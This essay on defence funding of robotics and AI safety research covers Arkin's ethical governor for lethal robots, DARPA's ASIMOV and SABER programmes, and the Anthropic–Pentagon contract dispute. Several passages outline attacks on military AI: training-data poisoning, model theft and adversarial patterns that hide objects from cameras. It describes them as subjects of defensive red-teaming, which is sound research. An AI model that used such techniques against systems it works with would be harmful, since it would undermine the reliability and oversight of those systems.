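In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) cites Unitree's indirect ownership by the body that manages China's state assets, and its official status as a "Little Giant". Fiorillo, the Boston Dynamics lawyer, told Congress that this status gives small technology firms access to provincial funding, lower taxes and grants. Unitree's entry doesn't mention the armed Unitree robots on Chinese television or cite ties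 to the Chinese army, although other entries do cite such ties, including the one for the drone maker CH UAV. The listing is therefore good evidence of state support for Unitree, but it adds nothing to what the public knows about who armed its robots.

Its effects are also limited. From 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts directly with listed companies, and a year later it may not buy from them indirectly, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. This should end Army purchases like those described earlier. The restrictions don't stop Unitree from selling robots elsewhere or from reading new research on legged robots, as its founder legally read Army-funded work from Pennsylvania.

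Other American measures in 2026 also targeted products. In July the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, citing national security, and China accused the United States of protectionism (AP, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, 2026). A month earlier, Fiorillo had asked Congress to restrict high-risk foreign robots and to establish a national commission on robotics, which bills in both houses would create. His company competes with the firms that such restrictions would keep out. None of these measures would limit what American roboticists publish. An ARL spokesperson told Martina that the legged-robot research had "strengthened the broader U.S. robotics ecosystem".

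Keeping the leg research secret might have slowed Unitree, but the 1985 directive would have required the Army to classify it, and the University of Pennsylvania doesn't accept classified work on campus. The project would have had to move elsewhere, and its students could not have published their theses. China would still have had the factories and production engineers that made Unitree's robots cheap. American forces could still have put rifles on robots based on the research, and the public would have found it harder to learn where the design came from.

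## AI safety research and defence money, 2006–2026

AI safety research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, resist manipulation and stay under human control. An army that wants autonomous weapons needs the same qualities in them, so defence agencies have paid for some of this research. The closest precedent comes from robotics. In 2006 the Army Research Office began paying Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, to design software that would keep a lethal robot within the laws of war.

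### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin knew military robotics well, and the funding list in Arkin's *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2014) includes DARPA's Tactical Mobile Robotics programme, which produced the PackBot, and a programme for unmanned ground combat vehicles. In the new project, Arkin reversed the usual order of humanitarian robotics by starting with a weapon and looking for a way to make it spare civilians.

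In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin argues that soldiers commit war crimes out of revenge, frustration or confusion about their orders, and that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". A robot doesn't need to protect itself, he writes, so it can hold fire until it is sure of its target. He argues that if robots could one day obey the law better than soldiers, this would save civilian lives and count as "a humanitarian effort".

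He called his control software an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and makes four checks:

1. Is the system certain enough about what the target is? Planners set the required level before the mission.
2. Would the attack break a prohibition, such as the ban on attacking hospitals? A single breach blocks it.
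3. Do the orders require an attack on this kind of target? If not, the robot holds fire.
4. Is there a weapon and a release point that would keep the damage to civilians and buildings acceptable? If not, the robot holds fire.

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral inside the zone where the drone could attack. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The software found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

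The second result follows from the software's search order. The software starts with the most effective weapon, finds the release point that does the least damage, and tries a weaker weapon only if that damage is still too high. The team invented these figures for the test.

| Weapon | Chance of stopping a small convoy | Distance at which civilians are at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Machine gun (chain gun) | 2% | 1 foot |
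| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet |
| 500-pound bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet |

The software stopped searching once it found an acceptable place to drop the bomb, so it never calculated whether a missile would have spared the taxi. The drone carried four missiles, which together had about a 59% chance of stopping the convoy if the shots were independent. Some commanders would have preferred to use the missiles, but the programmers had set the software to check the bomb first.

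Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), also describes software that warned operators about their responsibility before a mission, and a computer model of guilt that changed a robot's later behaviour. The project paid for half the time of three graduate students, part of an undergraduate's time and a tenth of Arkin's. The programme number on the report suggests that the Army funded the project as basic research. Arkin briefed a Navy weapons centre and an Army study on armed ground robots, but he reported no transfer to a weapon and has written that the prototype was far from ready for an army to field.

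### What the critics said

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the British roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that the governor depends on other software to identify its targets, and that nobody had yet built that software. Suppose a village has 100 people, five of them fighters, and the software identifies 90% of fighters but mistakes 5% of civilians for fighters. On average it would pass 4.5 fighters and 4.75 civilians to the governor as legitimate targets. The governor could apply every rule correctly and still allow attacks on more civilians than fighters. Machine vision has improved greatly since 2012, but even if the software mistook only 1% of civilians for fighters, about one in six of the people it marked as targets would be a civilian.

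Proportionality is the legal rule against civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military gain. Sharkey also separates its easy problem, choosing the weapon that does the least damage, from its hard problem, deciding whether to attack at all. Arkin's team handled the decision to attack with a table that set five levels of military importance against four levels of damage. At the highest level of importance, the table allowed even high damage to civilians. The team stressed that the values were hypothetical, but an army using the governor would have to choose real ones.

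Sharkey quotes a Pentagon advisory board that shared some of his doubts. It warned that treating robots as moral reasoners "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement".

*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* disputes the comparison between Arkin's governor and a steam engine's. The owner of an engine wants its governor to work, but a commander in battle may want the robot to fire when the governor forbids it. Arkin's design partly addresses this by requiring two people's permission to change the stored laws of war. But it also lets operators override constraints, so the safeguard works only if someone else checks how they use the override.

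Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because nobody could fairly be held responsible for their mistakes. A commander might not foresee the error, a programmer might not have intended it, and punishing the robot would be pointless.

Human Rights Watch also drew on Arkin's Army-funded survey of opinion about lethal robots. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin report 430 usable responses, just over half of them from roboticists. Most respondents (56%) thought it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life, and 69% thought robots would make wars easier to start. Because the team recruited volunteers through mailing lists, newsgroups and press articles, the figures don't represent the public. Arkin later supported a moratorium on deploying lethal autonomous robots.

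### DARPA's safety programmes

DARPA has since funded work on several problems that AI safety researchers also study and that hospitals and carmakers also need to solve. Its Explainable AI programme, which began in 2017, paid teams at Berkeley, Oregon State and other universities to build models that explain their outputs. It was meant to help intelligence analysts and soldiers working with autonomous machines decide when to overrule the software. The Assured Autonomy programme paid Vanderbilt, the University of Pennsylvania and others to find ways to check that vehicles controlled by machine learning stay within safe limits. Another programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, paid Georgia Tech and Intel to develop defences against inputs designed to fool AI, such as a sticker that makes a vision system misread a road sign.

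In January 2024, DARPA announced ASIMOV, a program that deals directly with weapons. Its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), sought ways to score how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous weapon handles it. The scores would follow the Pentagon's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Contractors had two years to develop a test and run it on simulated scenes.

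DARPA also specified how to judge the tests themselves. One measure was coverage, the share of combinations of situation and algorithm that a test can score. In the second phase, contractors had to simplify their tests while keeping at least 90% of the earlier coverage. They also had to measure how much a small change in the scene altered the score. These requirements measure how broad, simple and stable a test is, so a test can meet them all and still be wrong about ethics. The call provided for a separate group of advisers on ethics and law, but it also made following the commander's intent a key part of the programme.

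DARPA (2024) named seven contractors for ASIMOV, including Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab. The only university on the list was the University of New South Wales, in Australia. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reports that Arizona State University shares the New South Wales contract. DARPA said that ASIMOV builds neither weapons nor the algorithms that control them. Carnegie Mellon similarly counted Crusher as non-weapons work. ASIMOV's programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

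The newest programme, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, is closer to equipment in service. Under the programme, a team would attack military AI to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The team would poison training data, steal models and use physical patterns to hide objects from cameras. Its targets would be autonomous ground and air systems that could be in use within one to three years, according to DARPA's notice to contractors. AI companies do similar red-teaming before they release a model, but SABER's is meant to protect military systems.

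### The case for taking the money

Supporters of taking defence money argue that the Pentagon will spend it anyway, that careful researchers can steer the work, and that more reliable systems do less harm.

When one team refuses military funding, it usually goes to another. After SCHAFT gave up its DARPA funding, the agency invited three more teams to its disaster-response contest, including the eventual winner, KAIST. The Army's interest in lethal autonomy did not depend on Arkin. In 2007 it asked companies to consider "fully autonomous engagement without human intervention", according to Tufts University course slides quoting a call that Arkin had cited.

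Refusing defence money has more effect when the people refusing are hard to replace, as in the boycott of KAIST. Some AI safety subjects have few specialists, so a grant they turn down may go to someone less able or to nobody. That could be a reason to refuse, if their work would speed up a weapon, or to accept, if the army would otherwise go ahead with a less careful contractor. The argument that somebody else will take the money therefore doesn't settle whether they should accept it.

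The evidence that researchers can steer military work is weaker. John Blitch, who ran DARPA's rescue-robot programme, did not want to create armed robots, and the PackBot he funded stayed mostly unarmed. But Blitch managed the budget, whereas Daniel Koditschek's laboratory only received grants. Koditschek protested when Ghost Robotics showed an armed robot, but his protest changed nothing. The RACER vehicles rehearsed finding targets after their planned experiments ended, when the university researchers no longer had a say.

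Influence from inside government lasts longer but depends on who governs. Michael Horowitz worked with Koditschek on guidelines for military robots and later worked at the Pentagon on its rules for responsible AI use. In June 2026 President Donald Trump revoked Biden-era limits on military AI, and the Pentagon is to revise its policy on autonomous weapons.

The claim that reliability reduces harm holds for each use of a weapon. Nobody benefits from a machine gun that obeys a command eight seconds late, as SWORDS sometimes did. Total harm also depends on how often commanders use the weapon:

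expected wrongful attacks = number of attacks × error rate

If a robot makes 100 attacks with a 10% error rate, it hits the wrong people 10 times. If safety research cuts the error rate to 2%, commanders could order 500 attacks before the total returned to 10. Beyond 500, the safer robot does more harm overall, unless the extra attacks replace artillery or air strikes that would have been worse. No one can know what share of attacks will do so when a grant begins, but a researcher can ask what the new system would replace.

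### The case against

Opponents of defence funding agree that reliability matters, but object that an army is more likely to deploy systems it trusts. The SWORDS robots are evidence for this. The Army kept its three armed SWORDS robots behind sandbags in Iraq because it doubted their controls, and it bought no more. Better controls would have protected American soldiers, but would probably also have put more armed robots on patrol.

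DARPA makes the same connection in its call. It notes that industry standards often have to come before a technology spreads, and describes similar standards as "critical to wider acceptance of autonomy" in defence and civilian life. Research on ethics can also make autonomy more widely accepted. The Office of Naval Research paid for Lin, Bekey and Abney's *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), which aimed to guide research on military robots without hindering it, and to "head off a potential backlash that serves no one's interests". The philosopher Peter Asaro, who advised on it, later warned in an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a philosopher's work could help "justify and rationalize the development of some terrible new weapon".

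However, armies and police also use unreliable weapons. American soldiers taped a mine to a small robot in Iraq, Dallas police attached explosives to another, and Ukrainian units attacked with ground robots whose video links often failed. Withholding safety research is therefore more likely to delay weapons in a cautious army at peace than in a war for survival, when failures also kill more people.

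The argument that dependence on military money grows relies mostly on Benjamin Kuipers's account of colleagues whose grants became more military at each renewal. Such money doesn't always silence the people who receive it. Koditschek depended on Pentagon funding, yet he publicly condemned a company his students had founded, and Arkin called for a moratorium in a paper that acknowledged his Army grant. But military money can still shape a field less visibly. Widder and colleagues cite research showing that the Pentagon's move from patient funding to benchmark competitions changed the course and culture of language-processing research. ASIMOV's benchmarks could do the same to machine ethics by leading researchers to study the qualities that can be scored.

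The opponents' best-supported claim is that research results carry over to other uses. The founder of Unitree knew of army-funded work on robot legs, and the company's robots later carried rifles for the Chinese army. Software developed for supply convoys now drives missile launchers. AI safety methods may carry over even more easily, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully doesn't depend on what the instructions are. But this is as much an argument against publishing as against military funding, since kamikaze drones also use Betaflight, flight-control software developed by hobbyists.

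### Where the comparison with robots fails

Unitree needed years, along with motors, factories and emergency state funding, to turn published research into cheap robots. Anyone with a suitable model can copy a published training method or test in days, at almost no cost, so a university could have even less time to respond to a misuse than the roboticists did. Evidence of the misuse would also be harder to find, because a photograph can show a rifle on a robot but not which training method a drone's software used. The strongest evidence in the robotics record, a shared chassis or a documented transfer of code, will often be missing.

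Universities led robotics research for much of this history, and small companies then took it over. In AI, companies have the most capable models, the computing power to train them and many of the safety specialists. The Pentagon can buy a finished model from them without waiting for university researchers to build one. A university's refusal to do military work therefore deprives the armed forces of less than it did in robotics, and the terms of company contracts matter more.

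Published safety results can also protect civilians in ways that a rescue robot's design cannot. A test showing how often a system mistakes farmers for fighters would help journalists, courts and other governments challenge its use, much as Human Rights Watch used Arkin's survey. Publication can also help an enemy. A printed pattern that hides a truck from a drone's camera works whether the truck carries aid or ammunition, and a defence against the pattern exposes both kinds of truck.

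### The Pentagon and the AI companies

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 promise not to build weapons, or surveillance that violates international norms. Like the drone company Exyn, Google had made its promise alone and could drop it without anyone else's agreement. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for advanced AI.

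Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down within months. According to Freedberg's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026), Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial language model the government authorised for classified networks. In February 2026 Anthropic questioned Claude's reported use in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran. The Next Web's "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (October 2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's request, which the government refused, for assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and began to cancel its federal contracts. Anthropic challenged the decision in two lawsuits.

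"Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that in August a federal court in California found one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

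The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. To a safety researcher, a developer's ability to correct or withdraw a faulty model is a safeguard, but a commander may worry that the supplier could change the model during a war. Both views are reasonable, and the parties to a contract have to choose between them or give the decision to someone else.

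On 5 June 2026 Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum for the national security agencies. It replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum and moved the emphasis from cautious governance to fast adoption, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). According to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, steerable and controllable, and that no supplier can "disable, degrade, or modify" a system in use without federal knowledge and approval.

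Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) adds that agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. Freedberg reports that this includes companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI. The memorandum allows limited waivers, and the National Security Agency reportedly still used Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. The government could not easily do without the model, which gave Anthropic some of the leverage that the KAIST boycotters had.

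NSPM-11 calls for much of what safety researchers work on and removes one way for suppliers to limit its use. The termination order concerns companies, so it does not directly affect a professor with a university grant, though it may affect one who founds a company to sell the results.

### Questions to ask of a grant

If a sponsor can withhold approval to publish, the project can lose the fundamental research exclusion from export controls, and foreign students can be kept off it. DARPA promised that ASIMOV's work would be public, but its call for proposals offered only procurement contracts and flexible agreements called "other transactions", not ordinary grants. Researchers should get that promise in the contract, because a news release doesn't give them a right to publish.

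Money from budget category 6.1 is more likely to allow open publication than money from 6.3 or 6.4. But the category is a poor guide to the subject of the research, since the Army apparently used 6.1 money to fund a governor for lethal robots.

ASIMOV's call names the people who test weapons for the Pentagon as its users. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* lists the Air Force Research Laboratory's Munitions Directorate as a contact for one contractor's share of the programme. That directorate also sponsored the plasma drone project over which John Reece Roth went to prison. A researcher can ask the programme manager which office will receive the results, what it would use them for and whether it has already set aside money. Even if the manager can't name an office, one may still take up the results later.

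A university that owns a patent can refuse to license it to a weapons company. But under American law the government normally keeps a free licence to use inventions it paid for, so the university can't use the patent to stop the Pentagon from using the invention in weapons. Ownership can also change, as it did when Google bought SCHAFT and a missile maker bought most of Ghost Robotics. If a start-up will hold the rights to the code, data and patents, its founders can write limits on use into the licence before an investor arrives.

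A researcher who wants to leave a military-funded project may have students who depend on its money. Arkin's grant paid for half the time of three students, and many projects support more. A professor who objects to a renewal needs other money for the students, or the objection will hurt the students more than it hurts the sponsor. It helps to agree in advance on the changes that would end the work, such as a new military user, a limit on publication or a request to test on a weapon. SCHAFT could give up its DARPA funding because Google had bought the company. When a researcher leaves, the sponsor keeps whatever the team has already delivered.
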